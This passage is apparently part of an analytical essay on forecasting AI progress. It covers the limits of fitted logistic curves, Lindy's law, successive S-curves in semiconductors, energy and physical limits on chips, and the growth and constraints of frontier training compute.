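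Castro and his co-authors then generated noise-free data from the model itself and fitted the growing phase again. The range of possible futures was still wide. They conclude that better data would help but not be enough, since small differences in the parameters grow exponentially along with the epidemic. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem make a similar point about the plain logistic curve in *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*. They added tiny random errors to a known curve and refitted it 10,000 times. They conclude that a good fit up to the present does not imply accurate predictions afterwards.

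### Extrapolating without a ceiling

If a fitted ceiling is so unreliable, a forecaster might do better to leave it out. Farmer and Lafond tested this approach in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), using the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene. From every possible starting year, they extended the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, which they compared with the actual costs.

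They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so a lucky or unlucky year shifts every later year as well. If *m* is the number of yearly changes used and *τ* is how many years ahead the forecast looks, the average squared error should grow in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With *m* = 5, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and about nine times as large at twenty. The real errors grew roughly this way, but they were larger at every horizon than the simplest version of the model predicts, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

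Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, as would be expected if some of the trends were beginning to level off, although the long-range data are thin. This is a rather good record for a method that ignores ceilings completely. However, they had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to drop.

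Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar panels, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their central forecast implies about $0.27 a watt for 2024, but panels sold for roughly $0.10 by the end of that year.

The main alternative to extrapolating costs over time is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. It offers little independent confirmation because, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), its errors usually have the same sign as those of extrapolation and are similar in size. Both methods forecast unit costs, so their record is most relevant to price-performance. Training compute also depends on how much companies are willing to spend, and accurate forecasts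 of prices for goods such as polystyrene are not much evidence about that.

### How long an unexplained trend lasts

In his May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares the solar forecasts in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook with other forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early. The United Nations kept projecting that the decline in some countries' birth rates was about to slow, but the rates kept falling at much the same pace. South Korea's may finally have levelled off in 2025, but Colombia's and Chile's are still falling. His third example is a Wharton team that fitted a flattening curve to AI time horizons in early 2026.

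He chose these cases because they failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. The opposite error also happens, as when nuclear power's share of world energy stopped growing long before the date projected by the substitution curve. The energy agency's projections also rest on assumptions about policy and cost, not on fitted logistic curves. But the examples resemble the fitted curves in that each new forecast puts the bend near the date it is made.

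The usual justification for Lindy's law, Alexander's default for a trend that nobody can explain, starts from the assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed, *u*, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A trend that is *a* years old has a total life of a/u years, and it ends within the next *s* years if *u* is greater than a/(a + s). The chance of that is

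1 − a/(a + s)

Alexander's 22% is 1 − 7/9. The chance reaches 50% when *s* equals *a*, so "as long again" is the median. The average is infinite because the rule allows a small chance of an enormously long life.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same reasoning in 1993. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, so this method gave it a 50% chance of standing for another 2.7 to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. This is a weak test of the method because the interval was wide and it is a single case.

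Alexander's start dates of 2017 and 2019 are not the only reasonable ones for AI's current trend:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's first paper on chip density, 1965 | 61 | 3% | 8% | 14% |
| Deep learning, about 2010 | 16 | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-1-era language models, 2017 | 9 | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| The "scaling era", 2019 | 7 | 22% | 42% | 59% |
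| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 71% | 83% |

The rule doesn't determine which of these rows to use, and that choice matters more than anything else in the calculation. It also doesn't define when a trend has ended. Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been slower since 2023. If that slowdown counts as the end of a trend, a new one began about three years ago and is more likely than not to end within the next five years. If only a plateau counts, the old trend is still running.

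The random-moment assumption is also doubtful. People usually ask how long a trend will last once it has become remarkable or shows signs of strain, and neither is a random point in its life. The rule also implies that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. This is more reasonable for a wall or a book than for exponential growth in the use of a finite resource. Bacteria in a dish, for example, have less room left to grow after ten hours of doubling than after one.

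A known physical limit should override the rule. Alexander says an engineer who knew the limits of ramjets could have worked out roughly where the airspeed record would stop. Economic limits can be just as firm. Suppose spending on some technology has tripled every year for seven years and now equals 1% of the world's output. Lindy's law gives a 63% chance of the trend lasting more than another 4.2 years. But by then the spending would equal the world's entire output, so the trend must break earlier, and probably much earlier.

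Forecasters can use even vague knowledge of a limit instead of Lindy's law. For example, a quantity might double every year and have a ceiling between ten and ten million times its present level, with every factor of ten in that range equally likely. Because each doubling of the ceiling delays the inflection point by about a year, that point is about equally likely to come at any time from 3 to 23 years from now. The chance that it comes within five years is about 9%, compared with a 42% chance under Lindy's law that a seven-year-old trend ends in that time. If the highest possible ceiling is only ten thousand times the present level, the chance is about 17%. Treating every factor of ten as equally likely is also arbitrary, but engineers and economists can narrow the range by finding out how much money, electricity or silicon is left.

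## Semiconductors and successive S-curves

Hardware ought to be the AI input whose limits are easiest to estimate, because engineers understand the physics that constrains a chip. But chips have improved through a succession of technologies, and each can level off while the overall trend continues. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the most influential version of this idea, which comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argued that individual technologies plateau but that each builds on the ones before it, so together they form "a cascade of S-curves" whose overall trend is exponential.

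Suppose a new generation of some technology arrives every six years, with a ceiling eight times as high as the last one's. Each generation follows a logistic curve that takes four years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and the total is the sum of all generations. The total then doubles every two years on average, which is growth of 41% a year. In the six years after one generation passes its inflection point, the total grows by 42%, 23%, 22%, 39%, 63% and 65%, and then the cycle repeats. On a logarithmic chart covering several decades, these variations would be hard to see.

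If generations arrive *T* years apart and each multiplies the level by *m*, the doubling time is *T*/log₂ *m*. With an eightfold gain per generation, lengthening the gap from six years to nine raises the doubling time from two years to three. Reducing the gain to fourfold while keeping the six-year gap has the same effect. Both changes slow growth without creating a ceiling. The level flattens out if new generations stop coming, or if their gains shrink fast enough. For example, if the first generation brings three doublings and each later one brings half as many as the one before, the level never exceeds 64 times its starting value, or six doublings.

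A slowdown in such a trend is easy to misread. In the example, growth drops to 22% a year shortly before each new generation takes over. A logistic curve fitted at that moment might well level off at a real ceiling, but that ceiling would apply only to one generation. Forecasting the total requires knowing whether the next generation is coming and how much it will add.

### A fixed number of components

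Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, work out what happens when the supply of new technologies runs out. They multiply *k* logistic curves together, each with a ceiling of 1 and with inflection points a constant distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), *x* is time and α is at least 2. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each factor grows at a rate close to 1 until it nears its inflection point, and at a rate close to 0 once it is well past. The product therefore grows at the rate *k* at first, and at roughly *k* − *j* once *j* factors have levelled off. After the last inflection point, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. The paper's proof finds upper and lower bounds for the saturated factors and the growing ones separately, then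 multiplies them.

If three components each grow by 26% a year, their product doubles every year. When one component levels off, the doubling time rises to a year and a half, and when a second does, it rises to three years. Growth stops when the third levels off. On a logarithmic chart, the line bends downwards in steps, so a forecaster would see growth slowing long before it stopped.

That warning depends on a simplification. The theorem assumes that all *k* components raise the total from the beginning, but a technology that nobody has invented yet multiplies the total by one. If each factor instead starts at 1 and rises to 8, and the factors arrive at regular intervals, growth stays steady on average until the last one has arrived, then ends with little notice. Ge and colleagues use a factor of this kind to represent reasoning when they fit a related model to AI data. The theorem establishes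 that a fixed number of S-curves must run out, but how gradually this happens depends on the form of the factors. Ge and colleagues also warn that the multiplicative assumption still needs a lot of work to validate, and that judging whether another breakthrough is coming requires knowledge of the field.

### Whether single technologies level off

Kurzweil's cascade requires each technology to follow an S-curve, and the evidence for that is mixed. Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, popularised the idea among managers in his 1986 book *Innovation*. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort firms had put into it, rather than time, and argued that effort brings small gains at first, then large ones, then small ones again.

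Clayton Christensen tested this on disk drives in 1992 and was less convinced. Components did follow S-curves, but some firms got far more out of an old component than their rivals did before progress flattened, so the rivals' plateau cannot have been a physical limit. Christensen suspected that progress sometimes stopped because managers had forecast that it would and had moved their engineers to other work. In a companion article, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), he found that newcomers had the advantage in new ways of putting components together, but not in the components themselves.

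A forecast can also keep a trend going. According to *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought his law of chip progress had driven firms to invest heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors.

Sood and his co-authors propose a different shape, in which performance stays flat for a while and then jumps. They compared this "step and wait" model with eight others on 25 technologies in six markets. It predicted better than S-curves such as the Bass and Gompertz models, and better than a smooth exponential. Part of its success may come from the data they used, because the best product on sale improves only when a new one launches, so any yearly record of it will show flat stretches and jumps. Even so, the result is a useful caution, since in such a process several flat years are just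 the wait before the next step.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that exponentials describe the data better over longer periods, and that S-curves fit only short segments. But that claim concerns the best performance achieved by any company's product in a whole field, while Foster and Christensen mostly studied particular technologies within a field. Both findings can be true, in which case the cascade is roughly right. Applying it to AI hardware still requires identifying the separate curves.

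### Transistor density

Chips are made of transistors, tiny switches that turn a current on or off. *Neuromorphic engineering* reports 2,300 transistors on an early microprocessor and 200 billion on a modern GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. That is about 26 doublings in a little over fifty years, close to the two-year pace that Moore settled on in 1975.

Transistor counts overstate how much transistors have shrunk, because chips have also become larger. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) therefore measures transistors per unit of chip area, using the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild Semiconductor and then from Intel. An exponential with one change in growth rate gave doubling times of 17 months until the early 1970s and 33 months afterwards, but it underestimated density at every data point from 1999 onwards.

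Burg and Ausubel then fitted the sum of two logistic curves. The curves have their midpoints in 1979 and 2008, and each takes 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. They compared the models using the corrected Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The exponential scored −26, the two logistic curves −40, and a version with six smaller waves −46. In the six-wave version, density typically rises about tenfold in six years and then barely moves for at least three.

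The six waves line up plausibly with inventions such as the silicon gate and deep-ultraviolet laser lithography. But six logistic curves have 18 parameters, fitted here to at most 55 yearly readings. Burg and Ausubel also used an algorithm to search the data for growth spurts before fitting the curves, and the Akaike score does not penalise that search.

Chips released after 2013 provide a more demanding test. The upper curve has a ceiling of about 10 million transistors per square millimetre and had reached 91% of it by 2013. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre, nearly ten times the fitted ceiling. The exponential that Burg and Ausubel rejected, which doubles every 33 months, gives 88 million for 2022 if it starts from the curve's 2013 level.

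The comparison is somewhat unfair because TSMC, not Intel, manufactures the H100, and GPUs consist largely of repeated units that pack tightly. Burg and Ausubel also thought the next pulse of growth was due. In what they called a speculative leap, they fitted another logistic curve to the midpoints of the six waves and projected saturation after one or two more pulses. A tenfold rise is about one pulse, so the H100 is consistent with successive S-curves, but it shows that the ceiling of the latest wave was a poor guide to where density would go next.

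### Clock speed

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, has leveled off. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 66 million steps a second (66 MHz) in 1993 to 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in 2004, doubling about every two years. Twenty years later, the fastest reached only a little over 6 GHz, in short bursts. The H100 runs at 1.83 GHz, about half the clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processor in 2004.

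The explanation is a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. Smaller transistors need less charge to switch, so they switch faster and give off less heat each time. A transistor's power use is proportional to CV²f, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), *V* the supply voltage and *f* the clock speed. If its dimensions and voltage all shrink by a factor of 1.4, its capacitance falls by the same factor and the clock can run 1.4 times faster, so the transistor uses half as much power. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, so each shrink gave designers more transistors and a faster clock with no more heat per square millimetre.

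In the mid-2000s, supply voltage stopped falling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks some current, and at room temperature, changing that current tenfold takes a voltage change of at least 60 millivolts. A low supply voltage therefore leaves too little difference between the on and off currents. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink and faster clock leave each transistor's power unchanged, so doubling the number of transistors per square millimetre doubles the heat. Manufacturers held the clock speed roughly constant and used the extra transistors for more processing units working in parallel.

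The growth rate of single-processor performance then fell in steps, somewhat like those in Ge and colleagues' theorem. In their textbook *Computer Architecture*, John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that performance grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, by 23% a year until 2011, by 12% until 2015 and by about 3.5% after that. People who extrapolated the exponential in 2003 were badly wrong about single processors but much less wrong about the total computing speed of a chip, because parallel designs took over. Neural network training could use that speed because it splits very well into parallel work.

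### Performance per dollar

For AI forecasts, price-performance matters more than density or clock speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price-performance of AI chips had grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate uses sales and prices of 24 chips through the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. It multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits used to represent each number, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement.

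Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The performance per dollar of individual chips changed much less. The H100's rose by about 25% in three years because of price cuts and general inflation. Blackwell's GB200 offered nearly twice as much performance per dollar as the H100 from its first quarter on sale, and the GB300 offered 2.3 times as much.

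| Chip | Performance per dollar, end of 2025 (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 |

A forecaster might have seen a plateau in the trend in the summer of 2024 and an acceleration a year later. The 49% average is more reliable than either reading, but it is also based on twelve quarters that contain a single large change of generation. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling those quarters, so it can't reflect how much gains differ from one generation to the next. Reassuringly, a longer comparison gives about the same rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016. Over nine years, that is a doubling about every 1.7 years.

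The figures for Google and Amazon look better partly because Epoch AI counts what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its relatively high profit margin. Stronger competition could therefore make computing cheaper without any improvement in the chips. That would be a one-time saving, since a margin cannot fall much below zero.

Some technical sources of progress are just as finite. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally broke down a roughly thousandfold gain in the speed of single Nvidia GPUs at AI work over the previous ten years:

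| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (lower precision) | 16 |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 |
| Skipping zeros in the data (sparsity) | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 |

Measured in orders of magnitude, only about an eighth of the progress came from better manufacturing. Using fewer bits per number contributed three times as much, but Nvidia's chips have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4, which leaves only two more halvings before a number is a single bit.

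Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, consider it implausible that speed gains from using shorter number formats could continue. When they compare chips at the same precision, the growth rate is about half what comparisons across different precisions suggest, but speed at 16 bits has still doubled every 1.43 years since the mid-2000s. This includes gains from tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia's first version, in 2017, did 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, and later versions handle larger blocks.

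Prices doubled about every five years over the same period. Together, the two trends imply that 16-bit speed per dollar doubled about every two years, a little slower than Epoch AI's recent figure. These figures are based on peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the rate at which a GPU can fetch data from its memory has doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so a faster chip is mostly idle in work that depends on moving data.

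### The research behind the trend

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. It divided the research spending of the main chip firms and their equipment suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by nearly 7% a year. Some of the spending went on things other than packing in more transistors, but that seems unlikely to account for an 18-fold increase.

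Steady exponential growth in chips thus depended on exponential growth in research. If research effort stopped growing, the outcome would be a slowdown and not a ceiling. Assume that each doubling of the transistor count makes the next one harder by the proportion that Bloom and his co-authors found. With constant effort, the count after *t* years is then roughly

(1 + 0.068t)^5.1

times its starting value. It would grow 14-fold in ten years instead of 32-fold, and about 80-fold in twenty years instead of a thousandfold. It would never stop growing, although physics might stop it first.

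Research effort cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely, which is probably the most dependable reason to expect chip progress to slow eventually. AI makes the timing hard to judge, because sales of AI chips fund much more research than the industry could once afford, and AI systems may come to do part of that research themselves.

### How small transistors can get

Physical limits might at least show where the last S-curve ends. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* tries this approach for transistor size. It uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to relate a chip's speed to its number of cores (separate processing units) and its process size. Process size is the figure in nanometres that manufacturers use to name each production technology. Together, the two account for 95% of the variation in speed on a logarithmic scale. The model then extends both trends until each reaches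 a limit.

For size, the limit is most likely between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The lower figure is the width of the thinnest part of a prototype transistor from 2020, and a silicon atom is not much smaller. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by spending fewer transistors on each, down to a minimum near the lowest in the historical data, 600,000. The model's median dates for reaching the two limits are 2030 and 2033. Speed then levels off at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic. (*Predicting GPU Performance* also quotes a limit of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, but this is what one such chip would do in three years, before dividing by its price.)

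Those dates deserve little weight, because process names no longer match physical dimensions. In the "3-nanometre" process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart, and the industry's roadmap projects that this distance will shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. The name may therefore reach 0.7 nanometres long before any feature on the chip reaches atomic scale. Epoch AI found that process size closely tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor, but density depends on the spacing between transistors.

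*Predicting GPU Performance* quotes the same industry roadmap, which projects that transistor shrinking will slow and level off around 2028. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, a 2021 post by the blogger Veedrac, argues that plenty of room remains. Epoch AI summarises the post's estimate as a further 20- to 100-fold increase in density, depending on how well manufacturers learn to stack transistors in layers.

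The model also leaves out tensor cores, which account for a large part of recent progress. The H100 already does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, which is the top of the range the model gives for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. It reached that speed well before transistors stopped shrinking.

### How little energy an operation can use

Energy gives a firmer limit. All the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which someone has to pay for and then remove. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate the least energy that one operation could take on CMOS chips, the type that includes nearly all processors today. They count the energy to switch transistors and the energy to charge the wires between them:

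E = QN + CLNV²

*Q* is the energy of one switch and *N* the number of switches in an operation, with one wire to charge for each. *C* is the capacitance of a metre of wire, *L* the length of each wire and *V* the voltage. Because nobody knows how far engineers can push any of these, each gets a range:

| Quantity | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, *Q* | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | The thermodynamic minimum, with a margin for reliability |
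| Switches per operation, *N* | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch; control circuits add more |
| Wire capacitance, *C* | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre | Today's value, and one ten times better |
| Wire length, *L* | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the distance between gates |
| Voltage, *V* | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Today's chips use about 0.7; below 0.1, correcting errors would probably cancel the savings |

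The thermodynamic minimum is Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A switch operating close to this limit would flip at random too often, so the range for *Q* starts ten times higher.

At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching uses 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and his co-authors instead drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a typical value of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their value is lower because in most combinations either the switches or the wires use an unusually large amount of energy, which makes up most of the total.

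This figure is for 4-bit numbers. The circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should need 16 times as much energy, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, leaving room for a 200-fold improvement. In a shorter account of the work, Ho and colleagues give the range as 50 to 1,000 times.

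How long that room lasts depends on the pace. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. If it continues to do so from the H100's level in 2022, it reaches the possible ceilings in these years:

| Room above the H100 | Doublings | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 2033 |
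| 200-fold | 7.6 | 2037 |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 2042 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 19.9 | 2062 |

The last row is for chips near Landauer's limit, which Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts about 6 OOMs above present technology. For conventional chips, Forethought uses Epoch AI's 200-fold figure, so it doesn't independently confirm that estimate. Progress would probably slow before these dates, as chips approach the limit. Still, a 20-fold disagreement about the ceiling for conventional chips changes the date by only about nine years.

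Energy also limits price-performance. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules, enough for about 10²² 16-bit operations at the estimated efficiency limit. An H100 that costs $30,000 and uses another $3,000 of electricity over five years performs at most 1.6 × 10²³ operations, or 5 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. So even if the hardware were free, computing could become only about 2,000 times cheaper than it is on an H100. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, it would reach that limit in the early 2040s.

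In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines, which *Predicting GPU Performance* cites, the price of computing levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. A drop that large would also require lower precision, cheaper electricity or a new way of switching.

### Ways around the limits

Lower precision reduces both size and energy use. Going from 16 bits to 4 should give a 16-fold saving on top of the 200-fold improvement at constant precision. But a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one, and developers can use it only where a model tolerates the rounding errors.

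More specialised circuits could also improve efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 devotes around 50,000 transistors to each 16-bit operation it can do at once, while a bare multiplier needs about 5,000. The rest handle control and other tasks. A chip built for a single kind of calculation could remove part of this tenfold overhead, but it might become useless if AI developers changed their methods. The estimated energy limit already allows for very lean designs, so specialisation can bring chips closer to that limit but can't change it.

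Stacking transistors in layers lets a chip gain transistors without shrinking them. Joining several chips in one package, as Nvidia has done since Blackwell, gets around the limit on the area a lithography machine can print at once. Neither method greatly reduces the energy used per operation, though shorter wires save some, and a stack is harder to cool than a flat chip. If energy is ultimately the limiting constraint, stacking mainly postpones it.

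Reversible computing would change the energy limit. Conventional chips lose the energy stored in a transistor each time it switches. A reversible, or adiabatic, chip would recover most of that energy, and because it erases very little information, Landauer's limit would hardly apply to it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) describes conventional chips as fast approaching their practical limits and presents reversible designs as the way past them. Ho and his co-authors exclude reversible, analog and optical chips from their estimate.

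Any of these could be the next S-curve. The industry has spent decades and enormous sums refining conventional chips, and *Predicting GPU Performance* points out that even a rival technology that was better in principle would need a lot of time and money to catch up. If conventional chips run out of room to improve in the late 2030s, a replacement would have to be well along in development by the early 2030s to keep the trend on schedule. If it arrived ten years late, hardware would improve slowly for a decade, and during that time a forecaster could not easily tell the delay from the end of the trend.

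## Training compute and the limits on its growth

Since 2020, the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, higher spending therefore accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth, and better price-performance for most of the rest.

The growth can also be split into more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential to each component for leading models since 2018:

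| Component | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6-fold a year, while fitting total training compute directly gives 4.2-fold. The two figures differ mainly because developers disclosed different details for different models. Longer training runs accounted for about a third of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, and run length may be the first component to stop growing.

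### The newest models

Epoch AI gives the fivefold figure a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the compute used in the largest run grew about 4.3-fold a year between the two.

Estimates for other recent models are rougher, because the leading laboratories rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, based on comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It labels its figure for the larger Claude Opus 4 "speculative", because it had to guess how much bigger that run was than earlier ones. Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4 gives 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the end of 2026, but outsiders can't yet tell whether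 any run was that large.

At least one prominent model, GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Continuing the pattern of earlier GPT models would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI instead put more compute into post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. According to Epoch AI, it used a smaller model because post-training a large one takes more time and testing than competition allowed. Josh You expected no 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run before 2027.

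Model size has also nearly stopped growing. According to the Cyprus Mail, the market-research firm Omdia found in 2026 that the number of parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) in frontier models has risen only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold in the two years before. Omdia links the slowdown to AI agents, which get some of their performance from using other software.

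Parameter counts are a poor guide to training compute, however. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and, by this formula, was trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has only 2.3 times as many parameters but used about 130 times as much compute, because Meta trained it on over 50 times as much text. Post-training can add more compute without adding parameters. But if parameter counts stay flat, fivefold growth in pretraining compute requires fivefold growth in data.

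### Chip sales since 2023

Training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips for long. Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This slowdown could be growth levelling off along a logistic curve or a shift to a slower exponential.

With quarterly sales at the end of 2022 set to 1, sales were 6 a year later and 15 at the end of 2024. The formula for a ceiling from three equally spaced readings gives a logistic curve with a ceiling of 18.9, which allows growth of only 22% in 2025. But newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The sixfold rise in 2023 came largely from a product launch. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's sales of H100-family chips rose from about 32,000 in the last quarter of 2022 to 422,000 a year later, which is faster than sales of established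 products grow.

The data so far favour a slower exponential, but they do not rule out a logistic curve with a higher ceiling. Suppose sales are now at a tenth of their ceiling and growing 2.5-fold a year. On a logistic curve, they would grow 2.4-fold, 2-fold, 1.5-fold and 1.2-fold in the next four years. After one year, they would be only 6% below the exponential, which is well within the error of the estimates. The 90% interval for H100 sales in late 2023, for example, runs from 16% below the central figure to 19% above it. After two years, the gap would be about a quarter, and probably visible. Epoch AI already sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

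Prices can indicate the cause earlier. The cost of renting chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, whereas it should fall if customers were running out of uses for them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also lists a finding from May 2026 that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. For now, sales growth seems to depend on how fast manufacturers can expand, so their equipment orders should show a bend before the sales figures do.

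### A growing share of the world's chips

If the compute used per training run grows fivefold a year and available compute grows 2.5-fold, the share that one run needs doubles every year. Starting from 5%, for example, that share would reach 100% in about 4.3 years (log₂ 20).

The true starting share is probably below 5%. Grok 4's training would have taken about 145,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, which is between 1% and 2% of the AI computing power sold by mid-2025. Starting from that share adds about two years to the time needed to reach 100%. Longer training runs also delay the limit, because they increase compute without requiring more chips. If runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year, the chips' combined speed has to grow only 3.6-fold a year, and the share takes more than eight years to go from 5% to 100%. But no company can buy every chip or devote all its chips to one run,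 so growth would have to slow well before the share reached 100%.

"Available compute" here means the stock of working chips, while the 2.5-fold figure is for yearly sales. In 2025 the stock roughly tripled. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate and equal about 1.7 times the latest year's sales. If sales then held steady, the stock would still grow by 60% in the first year and 38% in the second. If chips last five years, the stock would keep growing for several years before levelling off at three times its size when growth in sales stopped.

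Whole laboratories face the same limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, the two start with 20%, their compute grows a third faster than the world total, and they reach about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total.

### How long a run should last

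A developer who wants a model ready by a certain date can train for longer by starting earlier, but must then start with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* that ends on a fixed date delivers effective compute in proportion to

L e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and price-performance grows 1.35-fold, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

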